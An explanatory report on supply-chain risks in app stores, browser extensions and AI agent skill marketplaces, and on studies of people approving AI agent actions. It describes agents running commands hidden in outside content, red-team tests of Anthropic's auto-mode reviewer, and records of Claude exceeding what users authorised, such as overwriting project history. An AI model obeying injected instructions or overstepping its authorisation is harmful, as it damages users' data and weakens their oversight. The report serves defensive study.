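This kind of notice can help developers who request too many permissions by mistake, as some of the developers Tahaei's team interviewed did. A dishonest developer can ignore it. The comparison also depends on every app having a manifest that Google can read.

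### Why a count of rejections is not a catch rate

Apple and Google publish yearly totals of the software they reject. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it blocked more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It also prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them, including nearly 800,000 updates to existing apps. Apple cited privacy violations for about 443,000 submissions and rejected 371,000 as spam, copies or otherwise misleading, and 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features.

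These three groups total at most about 836,000, so well over half of Apple's rejections were for other reasons. Apple also reviews for quality, and many of those submissions may simply have been faulty. Because Apple counts submissions, one app can add several rejections to the total if its developer keeps resubmitting it.

A store's catch rate is the share of harmful submissions it stops, so it also depends on how many get through. Google's count of 1.75 million blocked apps is therefore compatible with very different catch rates. Assuming all of those apps were harmful, the rate was 99.4% if another 10,000 harmful apps got through and 78% if 500,000 did.

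Changes in the total are just as hard to interpret. According to heise online's *Google*, Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024, before the fall to 1.75 million. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports Google's explanation that its defences now discourage people from submitting bad apps. That may be true, but worse screening would also lower the count. If attackers submitted 100 harmful apps every year and a store went from blocking 90 to blocking 70, its total would fall while more people came to harm.

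In the same announcement, Apple reported that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had been approved as ordinary games or utilities and were then changed to commit fraud. This figure is a minimum, since it covers only the apps Apple found.

Other companies can find some of the malicious software a store misses because they see the abuse on their own services. In *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues report that their method identified more than 1,700 malicious extensions with different code in six weeks at Facebook. Facebook passed the results to browser makers and antivirus companies. Such reports add to the list of known harmful software but don't show how much remains undetected.

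A store could measure its catch rate by adding test apps with known harmful behaviour to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers stop and how many they miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of abuse tested. Neither Apple nor Google reports such a test in its announcement.

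## Case reports of extensions that turned harmful after approval

Some apps, like those Apple removed in 2025, were harmless when people first installed them and switched to fraud later. Browser extensions can change in the same way, and security researchers have documented a few cases in enough detail to show when the extension changed and who noticed.

### When Chrome asks again

According to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, Chrome checks for new versions of an extension at startup and every few hours, and installs them automatically once the extension is idle. These updates deliver security fixes to people who would never look for them, but they also deliver anything else the publisher sends.

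Chrome asks users to approve an extension again only when an update adds a permission that triggers a warning. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome then disables the extension until the user accepts. Someone who ignores the request can't use the extension but doesn't grant the new access.

Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update meant to let his extension open two pop-up windows at once. The only suitable permission also covered websites' access to cookies, the camera and the microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the new permission. He lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 on an ordinary day, though he suspected that most of them had already stopped using the extension. He then made the permission optional, so the extension would request it only when needed.

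Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) point out in *You've Changed* that developers can avoid such losses by requesting more permissions than they need from the start. The re-approval rule therefore gives both honest and dishonest developers a reason to make their first request broad.

Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project on which Chrome is built, describes the exact test Chrome uses to decide whether to disable an extension after an update. Chrome records every permission the user has granted to the extension and not revoked. When a new version arrives, Chrome compares the warnings for those permissions with the warnings for the ones the new version requests. It disables the extension only if the new version produces a warning that the earlier grants don't cover.

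A developer can add a permission without a prompt if it has no warning, or if the user has already accepted a broader permission. Chrome also keeps a record of permissions that an extension no longer uses. If version 1 has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, people who installed version 1 get no prompt.

Most importantly, the test does not examine what the code does. An extension that can "Read and change all your data on all websites" could go from checking spelling to copying passwords without requesting new permissions. One powerful permission lets extensions monitor and sometimes alter web traffic. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* defends the lack of a warning for it on the grounds that it works only on sites the extension can already access. That reasoning is sound for access, but a person who installs a spelling checker is also agreeing to a purpose, and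 Chrome has no record of that purpose to compare with the new version.

### A hijacked developer account

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data. Its Chrome extension had more than 400,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024).

On 24 December 2024, an employee of the security company Cyberhaven followed a link in a phishing email to a genuine Google permission prompt, which asked him to give an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to his account. He approved it, which allowed the attacker to publish to the Chrome Web Store as Cyberhaven. Cyberhaven (2024) reports that the employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection turned on, but approving the app did not trigger a request for a second factor.

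The attacker uploaded a copy of the clean extension with harmful code added. The copy passed the store's review and replaced the original. On the affected machines that Cyberhaven examined, the new code targeted Facebook login data, apparently to access advertising accounts.

Ting (2024) reports in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the harmful code became active at 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it at 11:54 p.m., more than 22 hours later, and removed the harmful version within an hour. The code stayed active until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December, perhaps because browsers still had to fetch the replacement. The code affected only browsers that had updated automatically in that period, so not all 400,000 users received it.

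Neither company account mentions a new permission request. An extension that watches what employees do with company data on websites probably already had all the access the attacker needed.

The campaign that hit Cyberhaven affected at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total, according to a UAE Cyber Security Council notice published by ADGM (2025), an Abu Dhabi financial centre.

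### Years of normal behaviour

The Cyberhaven extension's legitimate owner was still monitoring it and had good reason to report the attack. When the publisher is the attacker, outsiders have to discover the harm, which can take far longer.

In December 2025, the security company Koi reported on a group it called ShadyPanda. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five of the group's extensions, which had 300,000 users and had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024, about a year and a half before Koi's report, an update made them download and run new code every hour. They then recorded the websites people visited and sent the histories away.

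Google had marked some of the group's extensions as featured and verified, according to Koi researcher Tuval Admoni, quoted in Information Age. Those labels may have been fair when Google awarded them, but new users who trusted them after the update were installing software that had changed.

The widely reported total of 4.3 million users combines two operations. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes 4 million to five other extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser, 3 million of them to one called WeTab. Koi found these extensions collecting every web address, search and mouse click. But only the group with 300,000 users has a dated switch from harmless to harmful, so 300,000 is the safer figure for people who approved an extension before it turned harmful.

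Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* reported that the operation was still active in Microsoft's store, although Google had already removed the Chrome extensions from its own.

### A new owner

An attacker can also gain an extension's existing users by buying the extension. QuickLens, which let people search with images from web pages, went up for sale on a marketplace for extensions in October 2025, two days after its publication. It grew to 7,000 users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the owner's address on its store page changed on 1 February 2026, and that the harmful update followed on 17 February. The updated extension removed security protections from web pages and fetched code from an outside server. Image search kept working, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

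John Tuckner of the security company Annex traced the sale and the update. He found that the harmful code never appeared in the extension's files, because the server supplied it later. A reviewer who read only those files would have seen a function for creating images.

It is unclear whether QuickLens users saw a prompt. HEAL Security's *Pixel Perfect Extension Abuse Enables Covert Script Injection and Security Header Removal* says that the update added two permissions and that most users got an ordinary permission request. But one of those permissions, for monitoring traffic, has no warning of its own, according to Chromium. If users saw a prompt, many presumably accepted it without suspicion; otherwise, the update went through the gap in Chrome's rule. Any prompt would have told users about the access requested but not about the new owner, which would have been more useful to them than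 anything else.

ShotBird, a second extension by the same developer, had 800 users and also turned harmful after its ownership changed. GajShield, a security vendor summarising other researchers' work, describes a larger campaign with 19 harmful extensions, five of which the attackers had bought from earlier owners. GajShield suggests that browsers should tell users when an extension's publisher changes. Any one extension would rarely change publisher, so people would be less likely to ignore this notice than one about every update.

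### Finding harmful updates by comparing versions

Pantelaios and colleagues searched the whole Chrome Web Store for extensions that turned harmful after an update. They collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 extensions between January 2014 and April 2020, and used user complaints to find the first harmful updates.

Researchers looked for extensions whose ratings had suddenly dropped and whose reviews contained words such as "malware" or "hijack". Hsu's team later found that harmful and harmless extensions had almost the same median rating, but a sudden drop can still be useful because it points to a particular update. The method also offers some support for the Felt team's idea that attentive users can warn others, though only where there are enough attentive users. It needed at least 50 reviews with ratings, which only 2,256 extensions had.

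Many drops had innocent causes, such as a new bug. The researchers spent about two months comparing the code of some 200 suspect extensions before and after the drop, and confirmed 45 as malicious. They then described each harmful update by the browser functions it had added, ignoring details such as variable names that an attacker can easily change. A program searched the other updates for similar additions.

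The search led to 143 more malicious extensions. When the paper appeared, 64 of them were still in the store, with 2,458,881 users. Malicious versions stayed online for 99 days on average. Some were gone within a week, but the rest often lasted for months.

The 143 extensions are about one in 1,500 of those collected, but that isn't an estimate of how often extensions turn harmful. The program could find only updates that resembled the 45 known ones, which came from extensions with many reviews. Individual case reports are even less useful for estimating the rate, because they exist only where somebody noticed a problem, favour extensions with many users, and leave out the sales and updates after which nothing bad happened. They do show that an extension can pass store review, earn a badge and have its users' consent, and still harm them later. How likely that is for any given extension is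 unknown.

### Edits to skills already installed

A skill is easier to change than an extension, because anything that can write to the skill's folder can change what the agent does. If a colleague edits a skill stored in a shared project, the others on the project get the edit when they next download its files.

Claude Code watches these folders and, according to Anthropic, picks up a changed SKILL.md within the current session. A person could therefore read a skill in the morning, approve its use, and have the agent follow different instructions that afternoon. In auto mode, Claude can load the new text without asking them.

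Sometimes the agent edits a skill file itself. Claude Code's built-in `/verify` skill checks that a code change works by running the program. It can save the steps that worked as a new skill in the project, and correct them if they later cause a run to go wrong. A changed skill file is therefore not in itself a sign of an attack.

According to Google, Gemini CLI rescans for modified skills when the user enters a reload command. It is stricter than Chrome because it prompts the user each time a skill is activated, while Chrome applies most extension updates without notifying the user. However, an attacker can rewrite a skill's instructions without changing anything the prompt shows.

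### Approval tied to one version

A platform could instead tie each approval to the exact text the person approved. It would store a content hash, a short string computed from the files, with the approval. Before loading the skill, it would compute the hash again and ask the person for a new approval only if the hash had changed. Cyberhaven published a hash of the harmful version of its extension so that customers could identify it, and a platform could identify an approved version the same way.

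Suppose someone has approved a skill that sorts meeting notes, and one line of it then changes.

| Edit to SKILL.md | Name, purpose and directory | Content hash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same |
| "Sort the notes by dtae" becomes "Sort the notes by date" | Same | Different |
| "Save the notes in `meetings`" becomes "Save the notes and the `tax` folder in `shared`" | Same | Different |

The hash changes after the harmful edit, but it would also change after a corrected typo, so the new prompt would have to show the changed line to be useful. People have a better chance of judging a sentence about a tax folder than the extension code that took Pantelaios's team two months to compare.

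Tying approval to a version would add prompts in Chrome, where the extensions in Pantelaios's collection averaged 4.4 versions each, but it could remove some in Gemini CLI. Someone who uses five skills once every working day now sees about 100 activation prompts a month there. If each skill changed twice a month, prompting only after a change would cut that to about ten. People pay less attention to repeated prompts, so ten that each show something new should work better than 100 that look alike. Prompts would not decrease for a skill that colleagues or the agent revise every day.

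Requiring approval for every update would also delay fixes. Cyberhaven's automatic updates delivered the harmful version and, a day later, the clean one. If users had needed to approve each version, cautious users would have avoided the harmful one, but those who accepted it would have kept it until they approved the clean one.

Chrome already lets company administrators pin an extension to a chosen version, which stops it from updating. One administrator can then examine a new version on behalf of everyone, but until they do, the whole company goes without the new version's security fixes.

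A hash also covers only the files that go into it. If a platform hashed SKILL.md alone, an attacker could change a script in the same folder without changing the hash. Even a hash of the whole folder would not cover instructions that the skill tells the agent to fetch from a website. Similarly, QuickLens's files changed once, on 17 February, and its owner could then send different code every few minutes without changing them again.

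## Audits of agent skill marketplaces

Some skills are already harmful when their developers upload them. Researchers have mostly looked for these on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. The security company Snyk (2026) reported that in February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there without a security review.

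ClawHub then had around 3,000 skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 on 22 June, and 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Most of the people Felt's team watched in the coffee shop checked reviews before choosing an app, but someone choosing a skill usually has none to check.

### Malicious skills counted in February 2026

Koi, the company that had exposed ShadyPanda two months earlier, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, whose skills told people to install malware presented as a required program. An AI agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious ones to 824. Koi did not report whether Yomtov also checked the later findings.

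Other audits from the same period produced much lower figures. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, and *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classed 49 of 2,556 as likely malicious.

| Audit | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
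| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

Excluding one campaign, Koi found six malicious skills in about 2,500. An audit's total therefore depends heavily on how much of that campaign it captured. Attackers were uploading dozens of skills at a time, so running an audit a few days earlier or later could change its total.

The firms also counted differently. Snyk included only skills that its scanner flagged and its staff then confirmed by hand. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), Snyk's later account of the work, acknowledges that 76 understates the true total. Four of the eight malicious skills that Snyk listed as still available have the same names as skills on Koi's list. The other four are not on it, though some may have been published after Koi's audit.

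Duplicates probably explain little of the gap, because both firms counted copies under different names separately. But counting copies makes the number of distinct attacks look larger. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) started with 703 skills that other researchers had collected from public marketplaces as malicious. Removing copies left 193, and after reading those, the team judged 148 to be intentionally malicious. In a second collection of 157 skills, they agreed with the malicious label for only 95.

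Snyk found 1,467 skills with a security flaw of any severity, such as careless handling of passwords, but called them "malicious payloads" in its headline. The first report put the share of ClawHub skills with exposed passwords or keys at 10.9%, while the later account puts it at 0.7%. The 10.9% figure matches the rate for suspicious downloads in the same table, so it may be a copying error.

Both firms sell protection against what they counted, so they have a reason to count generously. Koi used its report to launch a skill-checking tool, and Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, now lists Koi's product among its own. But Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check its claims.

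### Screening since February

ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and its own system, ClawScan. In June it announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector scanner uses a language model to read a skill's instructions. By late November, ClawScan was combining SkillSpector's findings with those of A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. The document's list of what an audit page combines omits VirusTotal in one copy but includes it in another.

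Each skill's page on ClawHub shows a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill would have if used as intended. A legitimate skill that publishes posts through someone's account might therefore get a status of Review and a risk level of Medium. OpenClaw warns that a Pass is not a guarantee.

This is far more than Gemini CLI's activation prompt shows, but it helps only people who visit the page.

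Publishing is still open to anyone. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that signed-in users can report a skill, and that ClawHub can hide listings and ban accounts. ClawHub may also act automatically against publishers who keep showing signs of abuse after a warning.

Between February and May 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked, and OpenClaw removed them.

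Yang and colleagues also surveyed other marketplaces. The directory skills.sh shows audits from three security companies, Gen, Snyk and Socket, while skillmd.com runs its own checks alongside scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. They found no scanner at skills.rest or SkillsMP, but Pandey and colleagues report that SkillsMP's documentation promises an automated scan at installation.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that since August only Enterprise customers have had Anthropic scan its marketplace's add-ons for malicious code, and that the company tells everyone else to read the code themselves.

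Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but it had tuned its scanner to avoid flagging widely used legitimate skills, so a clean result was likely. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that the security company AIR had found a malicious skill on skills.sh that all three auditors had passed.

Skills can also change after a scan, as browser extensions can. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described cloned skills whose authors later added password-stealing code. One family had 1.7 million downloads.

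### Three scanners that rarely flag the same skill

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026. Four of the paper's six authors work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, and the other two work for OpenClaw's foundation.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
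| VirusTotal | Known malware in the skill's files | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Risks in what the instructions have an agent do | 32,856 (48.7%) |

For any pair of scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that at least one of them flagged. All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases (0.69%), and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

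The overlap is low partly because the scanners flagged different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged about seven times as many as static analysis, so their overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of the skills flagged by static analysis, compared with the 49% expected by chance. VirusTotal and static analysis make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills flagged by static analysis.

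The three scanners' results overlap too little for all of them to be accurate detectors of the same thing, but each could still be accurate about what it looks for. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's disk through an account they are already logged in to. That score reflects how much access the user is giving. ClawHub judged the same skill clean because it openly states what it does. Agreement wouldn't prove the scanners right either, since they could all miss the same kind of attack.

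A language model produced ClawHub's final verdicts after receiving the scanners' results, so the verdicts can't establish which scanner was right. The model labeled 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means a person should review the skill before trusting it.

SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict and had no result for the other 192. Koc and colleagues stress how few this is compared with the 150 that VirusTotal flagged, but with so many results missing, SkillSpector's count is weak evidence of how much malware it would miss.

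### Testing scanners on skills with known labels

Xiong and Zhang measured scanners' accuracy by having two annotators with security experience assess 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. A scanner based on a language model flagged 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed human review, while VirusTotal flagged 25% and static analysis flagged 22%. The annotators would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

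The annotators flagged any clear concern that called for a closer look, so the 24% were not necessarily all malicious. The sample also came from just 276 skills whose files the team could match exactly to an archive from March.

Yang and colleagues looked only at malice, testing six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Neither Apple nor Google reports this kind of test for its own store. ClawHub's own fixed rules caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills but blocked none of the harmless ones. SkillSpector caught 69% to 94% of the malicious skills, depending on which language model it used, and wrongly blocked 7% to 22% of the harmless ones. Skill-vetter, which no marketplace uses, performed best overall. With its best model, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones.

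Most of the test skills were synthetic, and the scanners tended to do worse on those from real marketplaces. Even the best-performing scanner would raise many false alarms on a marketplace where most skills are harmless. If 200 of 10,000 skills were malicious, about the share Snyk confirmed, a scanner as good as skill-vetter would catch 186 of them and wrongly block about 617 harmless ones. Fewer than one in four blocked skills would be malicious.

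SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the roughly 84,600 ClawHub skills for which Yang's team had its results. People who got that advice about nearly half the skills they checked would have good reason to start ignoring it.

The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, settings or local files. Scanners flagged this access without adequately accounting for whether the skill needed it. For example, they flagged a phone-call skill for sending its access key back to the service that had issued it. Permission prompts similarly leave users to judge whether software needs the access it requests.

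Scanners that used a language model often detected the harmful part of a malicious skill but rated it minor or dismissed it. A person who reads the individual findings might therefore catch something the overall verdict leaves out.

### How much of a skill's reach its author declares

A skill can be dangerous without being malicious if it directs an agent with broad access. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August 2026 to see what each skill could have an agent do. Half of the listings contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could send data over the network, and 13% could reach stored passwords or keys.

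Little of this is listed where someone can check it before installing. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 (12.7%) listed any tools in the `allowed-tools` field. The field only removes prompts, but it is the closest thing in the standard to a list of permissions. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out something the skill could do and 22% (166) matched the skill's contents, so fewer than 3% of the 6,061 skills had an accurate list.

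An empty field can be accurate, since about three in ten listings had no capability that the team considered elevated. But developers cannot use the field to declare access to passwords. Those on ClawHub filled it in about twice as often as those on SkillsMP, yet 88% of their lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

A language model inferred these capabilities from the skills' files. When the team ran the skills in a sandbox, only about one in 12 were recorded using the shell, though a single run exercises little of what a skill can do. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has validated the scanner.

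Unlike skill authors who declare too little, developers of phone apps and browser extensions tend to request more permissions than they need. An app can't use a permission missing from its manifest, so its developer has a reason to ask for too much. A skill's author currently loses nothing by leaving something out, but proposed permission systems for skills would change that.

Screening for malice does not show users what a skill can do. Of the 1,621 listings that Pandey's team rated as giving the most exposure, 1,306 had no malicious or suspicious verdict. A marketplace could accurately report that such a skill showed no sign of malice without informing the person approving it that the skill could read their files and send them elsewhere.

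### Who published the skill

Google can use a developer's record to decide which apps and extensions to examine closely. ClawHub names an owner for almost every skill, but an account name doesn't establish who runs the account. Koi counted 29 malicious skills with names based on the name "ClawHub", a few with it misspelled and most with random characters added.

In June 2026, ClawHub had a problem with scope squatting, in which someone publishes under a prefix that seems to belong to another organisation (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an automatically generated news brief, reports that 23 of 1,508 listings used prefixes that looked official. None was known to contain malicious code. According to the brief, ClawHub removed them within two days of their disclosure and tightened its naming rules. Organisations can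 now ask ClawHub staff to review a disputed name.

A cryptographic signature could show that a skill came from a particular publisher and had not changed since it was signed. Koc and colleagues describe signing as proposed but not yet implemented on ClawHub. Verifying the publisher would still leave some risk. ClawHub marked a television remote-control skill from a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because the skill could receive commands through channels it did not properly disclose.

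### Instructions in prose

App stores built their scanners to examine code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found executable code in only 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. The rest were entirely text.

Fixed rules are bad at detecting malicious behaviour expressed in ordinary language. In a collection of this kind used by Yang's team, SkillSpector caught 11.8% of the malicious skills with rules alone, and Cisco's scanner caught 7.5%. Adding a language model raised those figures to 64.5% and 96.8%.

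Li, Guo and colleagues also searched for risky installation commands, such as one that downloads a script and runs it immediately. SKILL.md files contained between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many as the separate installer scripts, so a scanner that checks only installers would miss most of them. An agent reads SKILL.md for instructions whenever it uses the skill, whereas products such as Claude Code don't run installers automatically.

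Many such risks come from honest authors. The team had an agent use 200 skills with suspected flaws while it handled outside content that contained hidden commands. The agent ran the commands in 48.5% of cases, but they worked through a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases where the commands ran, they ran in the agent's own shell before the skill started, so even a perfect review of the skills' code would have prevented few of these attacks.

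One advantage of prose is that the person approving a skill can read it. In Koc's dataset, the median SKILL.md was 3,955 characters (roughly 650 words) for clean skills and 5,562 for suspicious ones, which most people could read in a few minutes. But 2.9% of the ClawHub skills in Snyk's audit relied on outside content that could control what they did while running, so reading the file would not show everything those skills might do.

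## Experiments and usage records on people approving what AI agents do

A person who approves a skill without knowing everything it might do may still be able to stop it later if the agent asks before each action. To measure how well people do this, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, and the field records of phone permissions don't include that information. Anthropic addressed this in 2026 by planting a harmful request itself.

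### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

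The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Refusals of risky apps also fell over three weeks in the experiment by Vance's team. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomly assigned people to get the command early or late, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In any case, repetition accounts for only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, the overall refusal rate would have risen from 13.6% to 17%.

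The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. People protecting their own work might take more care, as Busse's participants did when their bonus was at stake. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to justify replacing most prompts with its own reviewer, which lets Claude work longer without a person present. The announcement includes none of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the reviewer was built to catch commands of that kind. A favourable choice of commands could have widened the gap considerably, but it seems unlikely to have produced all 75 percentage points.

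### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

A person and a reviewer could both check every command, and either could stop it. Whether this is worth the person's time depends on how many commands each catches that the other misses. Anthropic reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
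|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer and a person together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person to every decision gained about half a percentage point.

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, so the commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people to spot too.

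A product could instead give the person the final word on whatever the reviewer flags. If people decided as they did in this experiment, this would stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both the person and the reviewer recognised. People would presumably take a command more seriously after a warning, but this experiment didn't test that. Auto mode is somewhere in between. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user to approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

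The 89% also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include some that people caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

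In the same article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The tester study suggests that people this careful are uncommon. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

Outside companies also tested the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in outside content. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without the reviewer, so nearly all the resistance came from the models.

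### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (the earlier article gave 93%) and takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. It also acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, which makes the approval rate hard to interpret. If ten of 1,000 prompts were harmful, a user who rejected only those ten would still approve 99%.

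| Person | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | Overall approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Careless | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

The careless person might refuse 30 safe requests because the agent was editing the wrong file or taking too long. Someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99%, and so look more careless than either of them.

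The tester study avoids this problem because it counts the harmful request separately. It would be more informative if it also included how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused those 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the command was.

People reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A rejection often means that the person wanted a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often people catch problems either. It does suggest that people read a description of their own task more critically than they read a command.

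By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allow almost anything a programming language can do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already turned off.

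A rule that allows all Python programs gives an agent the same freedom as the `allowed-tools` line that the notes skill's author could add in Manual mode. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules this broad because they would let commands skip the reviewer.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

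Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. Users who had pinned another mode kept it. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What developers report about their own care

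Surveys of developers also find that people approve agent actions without close review, though less starkly than the tester study. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven kinds of action. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

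Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or send it elsewhere without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that publicity about malicious skills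 will make people read prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close scrutiny.

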